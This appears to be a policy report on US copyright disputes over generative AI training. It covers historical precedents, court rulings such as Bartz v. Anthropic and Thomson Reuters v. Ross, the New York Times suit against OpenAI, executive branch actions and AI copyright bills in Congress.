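With both piano rolls and cable television, the new companies won in the Supreme Court, and Congress then made them pay rights owners but did not let the owners refuse. Picker, in *From Edison to the Broadcast Flag*, points out that fair use is also a kind of mandatory license, since the owner cannot withhold consent, though the user pays nothing. An owner who lost could still benefit. According to WIPO's *50 Years of the Video Cassette Recorder*, home video added more than $100 million of pure profit at Disney in 1986, ten years after Disney sued over the machine.

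### How long the law took to settle

Rosenblatt and Singer's eight-year figure for user uploads comes from a comparison of six music technologies. For each one, they count the years from when it became a mass medium for music to the last significant ruling or statute.

| Technology | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 1901, mass production of cylinders and discs | 1971, federal copyright in recordings | 70 |
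| Radio | 1924, national networks | 1995, digital radio must pay for recordings | 71 |
| Home taping | 1966, cassette recorders | 1984, Betamax ruling | 18 |
| Digital files | 1999, Napster | 2011, ruling on online music storage | 12 |
| Interactive streaming | 2001, first licensed services | 2018, Music Modernization Act | 17 |
| User uploads | 2005, YouTube | 2013, YouTube's second win over Viacom | 8 |

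If generative AI took as long as the last four technologies, American law would settle between 2030 and 2040. Rosenblatt and Singer warn against drawing conclusions from so few cases and make no prediction about legislation. They do think the timelines have shrunk, though most of the drop is between the first two technologies and the rest. Their method also favors shorter timelines for newer technologies. YouTube launched in 2005, so its timeline could not have exceeded 21 years by 2026, while the timelines for records and radio could have lasted a century.

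The end dates are debatable too. In *What's Past Is Prologue* (Rosenblatt, Bridy and colleagues, 2025), Rosenblatt ended the file-sharing fight in 2010, when the service LimeWire shut down, and called its 11 years the minimum for such fights. A year later, the end date was 2011 and the minimum was YouTube's eight years. Counting the Supreme Court's *Cox* ruling of March 2026, which also concerned file sharing, would extend the file-sharing fight to 27 years. The home-taping fight would have lasted 26 years if it ended with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 rather than with a case about television.

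The definition's omissions are clearest for radio, which it counts as settled in 1995 even though AM and FM stations still pay nothing for recordings. Record companies are backing a bill to make them pay, and broadcasters are backing another to prevent it. If "settled" means that the parties have stopped fighting, the dispute over radio has gone 102 years without being settled. The timelines also depend on their start dates. Streaming's begins in 2001, when it had few customers, and counting from Spotify's American launch in 2011 would cut it to seven years.

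Rosenblatt and Singer's explanation is more useful than their numbers. Rights owners often stop pressing for new laws when their revenue moves to a newer technology, as it did from cassettes to compact discs and from downloads to streaming. Rosenblatt and Singer suspect that the next technology as disruptive as AI is a long way off, so the dispute over AI would have to end through lawsuits and business deals. All six cases come from one industry in one country. In the European Union, the dispute over user uploads took at least 14 years.

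The data support only the modest prediction that American law on AI training will still be changing in 2030. A statute or Supreme Court ruling before then would count against this prediction if the law did not change in any important way over the following five years.

### Who will join forces

Rights owners tend to unite on enforcement but disagree over money. Studios, labels and publishers all supported SOPA. Labels, performers and songwriters quarreled for decades over royalties for recordings, and film producers asked to be left out of Article 17. Labels, songwriters and film directors did campaign together for a taping levy in 1982, but they left the division of the money to a tribunal.

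For AI, this predicts broad support for bills that help copyright owners detect infringement and sue over it, but disputes about who receives any payment for training. The prediction would fail if the main organizations of labels, publishers, authors and performers all supported a bill that fixed their shares of that payment, or if they divided over a bill that only strengthened enforcement.

Rights owners also tend to lose in Congress when an organized industry and many users oppose them together, as happened with the video recorder and SOPA. In the talk transcribed by Silicon Flatirons, Samuelson recalled that members of Congress would walk out of discussions of home-taping bills so that too few remained to continue. Sony's lawyer opened the Supreme Court argument by saying that five million households owned recorders and that the studios wanted to take them away.

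An industry can sometimes block a bill without its users' help if, like the broadcasters, it has businesses in every congressional district. Rosenblatt and Singer point out that the record business is concentrated in four states, while the four largest radio chains, even after a wave of mergers, owned less than a fifth of about 15,000 stations. The leading American AI companies are mostly in a few West Coast cities, so they probably need their users' support more than broadcasters needed their listeners'.

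This prediction may not hold outside Congress, since Article 17 passed in Europe despite opposition from Google and millions of users. In the United States, it would be proved wrong if Congress imposed a general duty to license training despite the joint opposition of the leading AI companies and a large campaign by users. It will not be tested if users stay quiet, which is quite possible because many people use chatbots for free, whereas owners of video recorders feared losing a machine they had paid for.

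### Who will pay and who will collect

Copyright bargains tend to hurt people who took no part in them, such as the users whose lawful videos Content ID blocks. With AI, those people are likely to be small developers, academic researchers and the founders of future companies. Samuelson notes that if Congress required developers to license the works they train on, companies that had already trained their models would have done so for free, while later rivals would have to pay. The companies now in court also have no reason to ask for a separate rule for nonprofit researchers.

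The EFF expects private deals to have a similar effect by entrenching the companies that arrived first with the most money. Lyons (2024), in *Generative AI's Napster Moment*, adds that companies with their own large data collections would have less to buy. This prediction would be wrong if a law or an industry-wide agreement gave small developers and researchers cheap access even if they had not helped negotiate it. It would also be wrong if start-ups kept building their own models at about the same rate after a duty to pay took effect.

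Intermediaries, such as publishers, labels and collecting societies, also tend to collect the money before the people who made the works. Samuelson gives a practical reason to expect this with AI. Developers think they need data more than rights, and publishers have the files while authors usually do not. The pattern is not inevitable, since the 1992 levy guaranteed performers and songwriters a share. Published accounts showing that most AI licensing money went directly to creators would count against the prediction. Even if the prediction proved right, that would not prove capture, because a publisher may have bought the rights fairly and taken the risk on books that failed.

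### Which rules will last

Dickinson argues that general standards tend to last longer than rules written for a particular device. Courts applied the Betamax rule to internet services, while the levy on digital audio recorders lost its importance as the recorders fell out of use. This comparison slightly favors general standards, because judges can apply a vague standard to almost anything, so a better test is whether a rule still decides cases. The compulsory license for records is the hardest example to reconcile with the pattern, since it is a detailed scheme that has lasted more than a century. But its wording was general, and Congress still had to rebuild it for streaming in 2018.

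An AI statute that defines training by the methods of the 2020s should therefore become outdated quickly. This prediction would be wrong if courts were still using such a statute, unamended, to decide disputes about a quite different kind of AI ten years later. Nobody can check that before the mid-2030s.

### Whether the comparisons hold

Famous copyright fights are a biased sample because people remember the technologies that led to lawsuits and forget the ones that rights owners accepted. Record companies helped launch the compact disc, for example, but Rosenblatt and Singer leave it out of their six cases because it raised no major new copyright question. The videodisc relied on prerecorded films, so its makers needed the studios' consent. Picker thinks this gave a substantial advantage to the video recorder, whose makers asked nobody for permission. A history made up of lawsuits exaggerates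 the content industries' hostility to technology, but it also omits products that nobody dared to build.

Both sides choose their examples from this sample. Copyhype answered the familiar quotations from Sousa and Valenti with some from 1928, in which the heads of Warner Brothers and Universal welcomed television. A reader objected that commercial television was still science fiction at the time. Samuelson quotes David Ladd, the Register of Copyrights, warning in 1982 that unauthorized copying had become "epidemic", and sees the same alarm in the AI lawsuits. But the fact that the alarm about photocopiers proved false is poor evidence about generative AI, which, unlike a photocopier, can write.

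People draw opposite lessons even from the same episode. Lyons compares AI with Napster and thinks litigation may lead to payments, as it did in music. At the Silicon Flatirons event, Ben Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association argued that Spotify could exist because courts had shut down Napster and Grokster. Samuelson replied that Spotify owed more to Napster itself, which had shown that people wanted an easy service with everything on it. Both are probably right, so a judge cannot use the episode to decide whether to stop a new technology early.

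Annemarie Bridy, a copyright lawyer at Google, rejects the Napster comparison. In the 2025 discussion with Rosenblatt and colleagues, she said that file sharing had no strong claim to fair use, created no new works and did only one thing, while AI has thousands of uses. Google benefits from this view because it is defending itself against AI lawsuits, but part of the view is hard to dispute. Home taping and file sharing gave people whole copies to enjoy, while training analyzes how words or parts of images relate to one another, which Samuelson considers closer to Google Books. The Betamax ruling helps AI companies less than it might seem, because it protected a manufacturer whose customers did the copying, whereas an AI developer makes the training copies itself.

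Other differences favor rights owners. Bobby Rosenbloum, a lawyer for digital music services, told the same panel that earlier technologies threatened the way works reached the public, while AI threatens the works themselves. Most streaming services divide a pool of money according to what people play, so an AI-generated song can take income from musicians whose work it does not copy. Unlike a taped album, which could replace a sale of that album, a generated song might replace almost any song. Google Books is a good comparison for the copying but a poor one for the competition that follows, because Google's search engine did not write competing books.

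These differences matter more for predicting court rulings than for predicting lobbying, which depends mainly on who is organized and who would pay. But lobbying has changed too. Sheffner said AI had "scrambled a lot of the traditional alliances". News organizations, whose lawyers had often defended fair use, sued AI companies, while film studios were using AI in their own productions. Companies have changed sides before. According to Boing Boing (2019), cable operators had joined broadcasters by 1976 in opposing home video recorders. With AI, however, more industries are involved at once, and more companies both own copyrights and want to use the technology. This makes predictions that treat the content and technology industries as separate camps less reliable.

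## AI training in American courts and the executive branch, 2020–2026

### Google Books

Both sides in the AI lawsuits rely on the Google Books case. In 2008, the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, and five large publishers reached a settlement with Google. The company would have paid $125 million, including at least $60 for each book it had already scanned, and would have been allowed to sell access to many of the books.

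The settlement would have given Google a license that no competitor could get, because nobody can find the owners of many old books. The Justice Department raised this problem with the court in 2009. Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement in March 2011, partly because it would have rewarded Google for copying without permission and given it an advantage over companies that had not. Chin thought Congress should decide what to do about unclaimed books, but it has not.

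The publishers made a separate deal with Google in 2012, while the Guild continued its lawsuit and lost. In 2015 the federal appeals court in New York ruled for Google, reasoning that the company used its copies to give people information about the books and did not offer a substitute for them. A search showed at most three snippets, each about an eighth of a page, and Google permanently hid one page in ten. Researchers working for the authors spent weeks trying to piece books together and recovered at most 16 percent of the text. Even so, Judge Pierre Leval wrote that the case "tests the boundaries of fair use."

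AI developers stress that the Google Books opinion let Google copy whole books without paying, while rights owners stress that Google offered no substitute for the books. The opinion supports both sides because it depended on both facts. It also binds the New York judge who will decide the cases against OpenAI.

### Ross, Bartz and Kadrey

In May 2020, two and a half years before ChatGPT was released, Thomson Reuters sued the start-up Ross Intelligence in the first major case over AI training. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. Ross wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions, which have no copyright. It asked to license Westlaw's material, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

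A contractor then wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labeled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. Ross's software learned from the memos which passages answered a question well, but it never showed users a headnote.

In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, mostly left fair use for a jury to decide. He changed his mind in February 2025 and ruled that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes. An appeals court agreed on September 29, 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the decision the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, described the dispute as "no more than an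 ordinary copyright case." Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose much like Westlaw's, advertised itself against Westlaw and won over some of its customers.

Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) gives the rights owners' view of the ruling. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court should not have protected the headnotes, under the rule that nobody can own an idea by owning one of the few ways to express it. That objection has some force, since Westlaw told its editors to follow the court's language where they could. But Bibas had counted only headnotes that differed markedly from the opinions. The ruling seems most dangerous for companies that use a publisher's work to build a rival to the publisher's product. It is a weaker guide to cases about general chatbots, which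 produce new text and have thousands of uses.

By the time of the ruling Ross had been closed for more than five years. It blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

Two California judges ruled on generative AI in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the maker of the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, calling it "transformative—spectacularly so." He also approved the scanning of purchased books. But he held that keeping the pirated copies in a permanent library was a separate use and was not fair.

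In *Kadrey v. Meta*, 13 authors sued Meta over its Llama models. Meta had considered licensing books but gave up and downloaded them from pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria treated the downloads as a step toward training rather than a separate use, and ruled for Meta. The authors had no evidence that Meta's downloads had helped the pirate libraries, and Llama could not reproduce more than 50 words from any of their books.

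| | *Ross* | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Legal search engine | General chatbot | General language model |
| Purpose of training | Much like Westlaw's | Highly transformative | Highly transformative |
| Pirated copies | Not an issue | Separate infringement | Part of training, and not decisive |
| Lost fees for training licenses | Counted by the trial judge | Did not count | Did not count |
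| Market dilution | Not needed, since the products competed directly | Rejected | Accepted in principle, but not proved |
| Outcome | Not fair use | Training fair, pirate library not fair | Fair use on this evidence |

The judges split over whether lost license fees count as harm, the same circular problem that arose in the photocopying cases. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count fees that would be due only if the use were unlawful, while Bibas counted harm to a potential market for data to train legal AI. The federal appeals court in New York had accepted lost fees as harm in the Texaco case, so news publishers, who have sold licenses to several AI companies, can make this argument more easily in New York than in California.

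### Market dilution

Market dilution is the theory that AI outputs harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if no output copies a protected work. A model trained on novels can write novels far faster than people can, and a reader who buys one may not buy a human author's. Chhabria thought this theory would often decide these cases, and wrote that developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders" for training material. But Meta won because the plaintiffs had barely mentioned this harm. Alsup had rejected a similar argument two days earlier, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write well produces more competing books.

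The U.S. Department of Justice made the most detailed attack on the theory in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the OpenAI litigation. The filing argues that training and output are different uses, and that training by itself shows the public nothing. It adds that copyright protects an author's expression, so a new book that does not resemble an old one cannot cause the kind of harm copyright law recognizes. Its example is Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. Under Chhabria's logic, the filing claims, Didion would have owed Hemingway damages for everything she later published.

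Didion is a weak example, because one writer could not flood the market for fiction. The department also separates training from output inconsistently. It counts what a trained model can do, such as translating text or helping someone write a song, as a benefit of training, but excludes the model's outputs when it considers the harm. The analysis should include lost sales if it includes the benefits of using a model.

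The point about ordinary competition is much stronger. Chhabria himself acknowledged that this kind of indirect harm had never made a difference in a case before. Causation is also a problem. Suppose a developer trained a model only on books that were licensed or out of copyright, and it wrote romance novels just as well. Human romance novelists would lose the same sales, but nobody would have infringed their copyrights. A plaintiff should therefore have to show how much the developer's unauthorized copying of protected books increased the competition.

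A royalty for training would also miss many of the people dilution hurts. A novelist publishing a first book in 2027 may lose sales to AI without having written anything in the training data. Dilution is a real threat to people who write for a living, but an awkward basis for deciding who should pay whom.

Book publishers sued Meta in May 2026 and Google that July, and these suits will further test the dilution theory. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) places dilution at the center of both.

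### What Anthropic paid

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated books. He had allowed the three authors to represent copyright owners across the country, and in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The settlement covered 482,460 works, or about $3,109 per work before legal fees, with authors and publishers generally sharing the money.

| | Per work | For 482,460 works |
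|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statutory minimum | $750 | $361.8 million |
| Settlement | About $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| Maximum if not willful | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum if willful | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

The settlement was about four times the minimum statutory damages and 2 percent of the maximum. A jury would probably not have awarded anything near $72 billion, but a company could hardly ignore the possibility. Anthropic's potential liability was so large because in 1976 Congress did not adopt the Copyright Office's proposal to cap the total statutory damages in a lawsuit.

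Many of the seven million pirated copies were duplicates. The settlement also excluded books not registered with the Copyright Office in time, which kept out many foreign and self-published authors. Divided among all the pirated copies, the money would have come to about $214 each.

Alsup had ruled that training was lawful, so Anthropic was paying for pirating the books, although people often cite the settlement as a price for AI training. The deal covered only past conduct, required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, and gave it no license for future training. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company could buy one secondhand copy of each book, scan it, and train on the scans without owing the copyright holders anything.

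### New York Times v. OpenAI

The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. A dozen suits, including these two, went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025 (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026). In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to rule on fair use without a trial. By November 24 they had finished their written arguments and were waiting for a hearing date, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

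The publishers' best argument is that ChatGPT competes with them in two ways. It learned to write from their articles, and it can now look up news on the web and summarize it for someone who might otherwise have visited their sites. In October the publishers argued that neither use was fair and that putting articles online had not given OpenAI permission to copy them (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026).

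OpenAI replies that the publishers confuse training with web browsing. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's evidence. In a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI's expert found 24 that reproduced text word for word, or about one in 830,000. This supports the claim that people do not use ChatGPT as a free copy of the newspaper. The count is little help in judging summaries, which may replace a visit to the newspaper's site without repeating a sentence. Even at this low rate, a billion conversations would produce about 1,200 cases.

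The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a position between the two. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports the foundation's view that training ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. This distinction fits the Google Books ruling quite well, because Leval considered what Google stored separately from what it showed. It also suits news, since a model trained on last year's articles has to look up today's events to report them. If Stein adopted the distinction, the publishers could lose on training and still sell valuable licenses for fetching and reproducing their articles.

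The publishers are suing over 10.8 million works. At $750 per work, the minimum damages would be $8.1 billion, and the maximum for willful infringement would be $1.62 trillion. OpenAI disputes who owns millions of the articles and whether the publishers registered them. It also disputes whether damages should be calculated per article. The statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, so counting a newspaper issue as one work instead of a hundred would greatly reduce the total.

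Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Book publishers, record labels, music publishers and the actors' and writers' unions supported the plaintiffs. OpenAI's supporters included technology trade groups, libraries, the EFF and Khosla Ventures, an OpenAI investor. The American Council of the Blind joined a brief with library associations and two technology trade groups, an alliance much like those Yandle described between moral and commercial interests. Rick Boucher, who in 1997 had proposed the narrower ban on breaking digital locks, also supported OpenAI.

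Both sides publicized the briefs that supported them. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rights owners' lobby, Harfield (2026) said in *Majority of 'In Re* that most of the briefs backed the plaintiffs. OpenAI published extracts from 20 that backed it and left out Wikimedia's. The split among writers is more informative than either count. The Authors Guild is suing OpenAI, while Authors Alliance, which represents authors who want their work to circulate widely, supports it. The labels, publishers and unions agree that OpenAI infringed, but they do not have to agree in this case on how to divide royalties.

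### Digital locks and copyright notices

A ruling that training is fair use would not end the lawsuits, because some of the claims are about breaking digital locks, to which fair use is generally no defense. Rights owners would therefore like courts to treat the barriers around websites as digital locks.

The weakest barrier is a robots.txt file, in which a website's owner asks automated programs to stay away from certain pages. Ziff Davis, which owns the technology sites CNET and PCMag, argued that OpenAI had bypassed an access control by ignoring such requests. Stein dismissed the claim in December 2025, comparing the file to a keep-off-the-grass sign, which does not control access to the lawn. McKool Smith, a law firm that tracks the cases, reports that the court also refused to let a plaintiff amend claims of this kind because the amendment would have been futile. These rulings seem correct,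 since section 1201 protects measures that effectively control access, and a program can ignore robots.txt and read the page without bypassing any such measure.

A login or a paywall is a better candidate. OpenAI denies bypassing paywalls and says it got much of its data from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web. In September 2025, record companies added a stronger lock-breaking claim to their suit against Suno, an AI music service, accusing it of defeating YouTube's protection against downloading. Suno replied that anyone may watch YouTube, so the protection controls copying, not access. Congress left people free to break copy controls when making fair use of a work. If courts accept Suno's argument, that freedom will protect an AI company.

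Other claims concern copyright management information, such as the title, author's name and copyright notice attached to a work. Section 1202 of the copyright statute forbids removing this information if the remover knows, or should know, that doing so will help or hide infringement. Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, and owners can claim them without having registered the work. The exemption from registration appeals to news sites, which publish too many articles to register each one.

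The claims have had mixed results. In November 2024 a New York judge dismissed a suit by two news outlets because, as Law360's *Mealey's Copyright* explains, they had not shown that removing the information injured them if the articles were not distributed. A similar claim by *The Intercept* survived in part. Chhabria rejected the *Kadrey* plaintiffs' claim after finding that Meta's training was fair use, because there was no infringement for Meta to hide. Under that reasoning, section 1202 gives owners little help once they have lost on fair use, so a lock-breaking claim could be more useful to them.

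### Appeals to the executive branch

While the cases were pending, both sides also sought support from the government. Rights owners found it at the Copyright Office, which had collected more than 10,000 comments on AI from them, AI companies and the public. In May 2025 the Office released an advance version of its report on training. It concluded that some training would be fair use, but that using huge collections of works to produce commercial content that competes with them went beyond fair use, especially if the works were obtained illegally. The Office accepted market dilution as a form of harm and counted the availability of licenses against unlicensed training. It also recommended letting licensing develop without government intervention for now.

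The day after the report appeared, the White House dismissed Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Office as Register of Copyrights. It had fired the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, two days earlier. Perlmutter sued, arguing that only a lawfully appointed Librarian could remove the Register and that the president had no power to install Todd Blanche, a Justice Department official, as acting Librarian. An appeals court let her keep working while the case continued, and on June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court refused to suspend that order (Mount, 2026, *SCOTUS Scraps Trump's Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now*). The administration has since asked the appeals court again to let it remove her, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

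The report may have caused Perlmutter's dismissal, affected its timing, or made no difference. Many people concluded from the timing that it was the cause. But the White House had fired Hayden before the report came out, for separate political reasons. President Trump also reposted a comment accusing "tech bros" of trying to steal creators' copyrights, which would be odd if he had meant the dismissal to help AI companies.

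AI companies' requests to the White House are much better documented. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the administration to protect fair use for training in its forthcoming AI Action Plan. According to TechSpot, the company argued that the United States would otherwise lose its lead over China. Google made a similar request. More than 400 actors, directors and musicians signed a letter urging the White House not to weaken copyright for AI companies. The plan, published in July, did not address the issue, but Trump said at its launch that an AI program could not succeed if it had to pay for every article and book.

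In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework for AI, which said that training on copyrighted material does not by itself violate copyright law but left the question to the courts. It suggested that Congress might make collective licensing easier, without saying when anyone needed a license. It also suggested that Congress might protect people from unauthorized digital copies of their voice or appearance. The administration thus agreed with AI companies about training and offered rights owners some of what they wanted on AI outputs.

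On September 1 the Justice Department argued to Stein that training is fair use. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, says this appears to be the government's first direct intervention in a case about AI training. The department argued that a duty to pay would put American companies at a disadvantage against rivals in countries that do not consistently respect American copyrights. It also said that only the largest developers might be able to afford licenses and that the fees would mostly subsidize "old mainstream media companies." In a footnote, the department took no position on whether licensing was feasible.

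Fischer and Flynn (2026), in the Axios article *Scoop*, cited sources who said the filing surprised the Copyright Office and the patent office. A senior political appointee and one of his staff signed it. Fischer and Flynn noted that no career antitrust lawyers signed it, although it made an argument about competition. They did not report who had asked for the filing, and the Justice Department did not respond to them.

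### Capture or national interest

The case for regulatory capture is that OpenAI asked the administration to adopt a legal position and, a year and a half later, the government presented that position in OpenAI's lawsuit. The Copyright Office, which Congress had chosen to advise it on copyright, disagreed and apparently was not consulted. In its filing, the department dismissed Perlmutter's view in a footnote, cited web pages by OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence of AI's scientific benefits, and relied on OpenAI's statement that it had taken steps to prevent copying in outputs. Regulators often depend on the industry for facts, but here the department was supporting one side in a dispute about those facts.

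The Justice Department's filing can be defended as a reasonable legal conclusion that the government reached for its own reasons. The United States has a real interest in a technology with military uses, and two judges had already found language-model training highly transformative. Sag, who has written about computer analysis and copyright since 2009, broadly agrees with the filing in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026) and adds that licensing cannot work for the billions of works that advanced models need. Techdirt's *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026) agrees with the argument but says the department has no credibility. The department also declined to defend every output, which left OpenAI exposed on the part of its business that most resembles publishing.

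The national-interest argument is weakest on cost. In the month Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, it also announced that it had raised $13 billion from investors. One settlement over half a million books cannot show what licensing everything would cost, but it suggests that AI companies can survive large copyright bills. The filing's claim about competition is stronger for start-ups than for OpenAI. It resembles the department's 2009 objection to the Google Books settlement, which was that one company would get rights nobody else could buy. In 2026 the department worried that everyone would need rights only a few could afford.

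Hostility to the *Times* is another possible motive. Trump had sued the newspaper for defamation in 2025, and Fischer and Flynn describe a pattern in which the government intervened in lawsuits in ways that helped the administration's media allies or opposed news outlets. The department named the *Times* throughout its filing but said its arguments applied equally to the book authors and the other publishers.

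Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, proving capture requires evidence that the industry caused the government to depart from the public interest. OpenAI's request is public, but the government's later agreement does not prove that the request caused such a departure, particularly when independent scholars agree too. Excluding the Copyright Office is a sign of a bad process, but it does not prove that the Office was right. The Office's view is also not a neutral measure of the public interest, because it has long dealt mostly with copyright owners.

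The filing may also matter less than either side hopes. Stein is free to ignore it. Ross told the appeals court in its own case about the filing, and Thomson Reuters replied that the filing did not support Ross's defense, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The appeals court ruled against Ross less than a month after the department filed it.

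## AI copyright bills in Congress and the coalitions behind them

While judges considered whether AI training is fair use, members of Congress introduced bills that would settle the question by statute or make the judges' answer matter less. Some bills cover what developers may copy to train a model and what they must disclose about it. Others cover outputs, such as a fake recording in a singer's voice. The two kinds of bills have different coalitions behind them because some technology companies that defend unlicensed training also support rules on outputs.

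### Bills about training

The TRAIN Act is the most modest of the training bills. Few developers publish lists of the works they trained on, so a songwriter may not know whether they have grounds to sue. The U.S. Senate's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025) would let copyright owners who believe in good faith that a developer trained a generative model on their work request a subpoena from the clerk of a federal trial court. If the paperwork was in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena, and the developer would have to hand over copies of the owner's works or records that identify them with certainty. Owners could ask only about their own works and would have to keep the answer confidential. A court could penalize requests made in bad faith.

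A developer that ignored the subpoena would face a presumption that it had copied the work. This penalty is weak because the developer could still argue fair use. But a court could also enforce the subpoena under its ordinary rules, and the records might show that the copies were pirated, the issue that led Anthropic to settle.

The bill's four Senate sponsors were Democrats Peter Welch and Adam Schiff and Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley. A House version followed in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *New House Bill on AI Transparency Aims to Pull Back the Curtain*. *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025*, a 2025 summary from the Office of Senator Peter Welch, lists 25 endorsers, including record labels, music publishers, songwriters, book publishers, the Authors Guild and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Several of these groups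 have fought one another over royalties for decades, but they can agree on the TRAIN Act because it would give all of them information without dividing any money among them.

The Motion Picture Association (MPA) and the News/Media Alliance, which represents news publishers, are not on the list. They may not oppose the bill, but film studios have a reason to hesitate. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who retrains or fine-tunes a generative model for their own use, so a studio that adapted a model for visual effects could receive subpoenas as well as send them.

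The definition has no exemption for small companies either. Joe Mullin of the EFF, writing on Techdirt, makes a related objection to a California bill that would require developers to list the registered works they train on. The Copyright Office has no machine-readable list to check against, and Mullin expects the burden to entrench the largest AI companies. The TRAIN Act is easier to comply with because the copyright owner has to come forward and identify the works, but a start-up with poor records might still struggle to search billions of files for one photograph.

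Two other bipartisan transparency bills appeared in 2026. Schiff and John Curtis introduced the CLEAR Act, which covers reporting and labeling, in February, according to the Council for Innovation Promotion (2026), which lobbies for stronger intellectual property rights. News publishers have more visibly supported the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, sponsored by Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján. Editor and Publisher's *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill* reports that 131 organizations signed a letter supporting it. Publishers can use information about bots to control current access to their sites, whereas training records mostly help them sue over past copying.

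The COPIED Act would go further by requiring consent for some training. Maria Cantwell, Blackburn and Martin Heinrich reintroduced it in April 2025. It would have a federal standards agency develop guidelines for provenance information, which is data attached to a file to record where it came from. The bill would require the owner's consent to remove that information for certain commercial purposes, or to train a model on a copyrighted work that carries it. Its supporters have included the record labels' association and the National Association of Broadcasters, which still oppose each other over radio royalties. A lot of older material has no provenance information, so the bill would mainly protect works that owners label from now on.

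Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act in July 2025, days after Hawley chaired a hearing on AI training. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that at the hearing, the lawyer Maxwell Pritt accused AI companies of the largest domestic piracy of intellectual property in American history. The novelist David Baldacci said he felt that someone had stolen everything he had ever created. The bill would let individuals sue a company that used their personal data or copyrighted work without express consent. They could recover the greatest of their losses, three times the company's profits from the misuse, or $1,000, and possibly punitive damages as well. The bill covers unregistered works, so it could help the self-published writers whom the Anthropic settlement left out.

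Both bills create new grounds for lawsuits instead of amending the fair use factors. An AI company could therefore win on fair use and still owe damages, much as a person can make fair use of a film and still be liable for decrypting the disc. This is why the bills appeal to rights owners, but it is a serious drawback for everyone else, because fair use lets courts distinguish a nonprofit researcher from a company building a rival product.

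### The bill with Trump's name on it

In March 2026 Blackburn released a nearly 300-page discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Under it, unlicensed training on copyrighted works would never be fair use. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the draft also provides for subpoenas for training data and would deny fair use to certain derivative uses. It includes the NO FAKES Act, child safety rules and provenance standards as well. According to IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, it would also end Section 230, the law that shields websites from most liability for what users post, and require audits of AI systems for political bias.

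Two days after Blackburn's draft appeared, the White House released a framework that took the opposite position on AI training.

Blackburn's draft drew support from an unusually broad range of groups. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026) lists labels, music publishers, film studios, news publishers and the Authors Guild alongside conservative campaigners, AI safety groups and parents whose children died after online harms. Most of the statements from child safety and AI safety groups do not mention copyright, so the list is poor evidence that these groups want to abolish fair use for training. The draft gave each group something it wanted in return for accepting the rest, and the negotiators of the 1976 Act built support for their bill the same way.

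Rights owners' statements also varied. The head of the music publishers' association attacked "fake fair use arguments". The RIAA wrote that courts had "made clear" that training requires a license, although both California rulings of June 2025 had favored the developers on training itself. The MPA thanked Blackburn for protecting intellectual property while "facilitating responsible AI innovation" and did not mention training. SAG-AFTRA, which supports both the TRAIN Act and the NO FAKES Act, is not on the list.

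The draft also divided conservatives. Mike Davis of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, called it a "major MAGA victory". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, argued in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) that the draft's core provisions seemed aimed at undermining American technological leadership, and gave the clause on fair use as its first example.

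### Voices and faces

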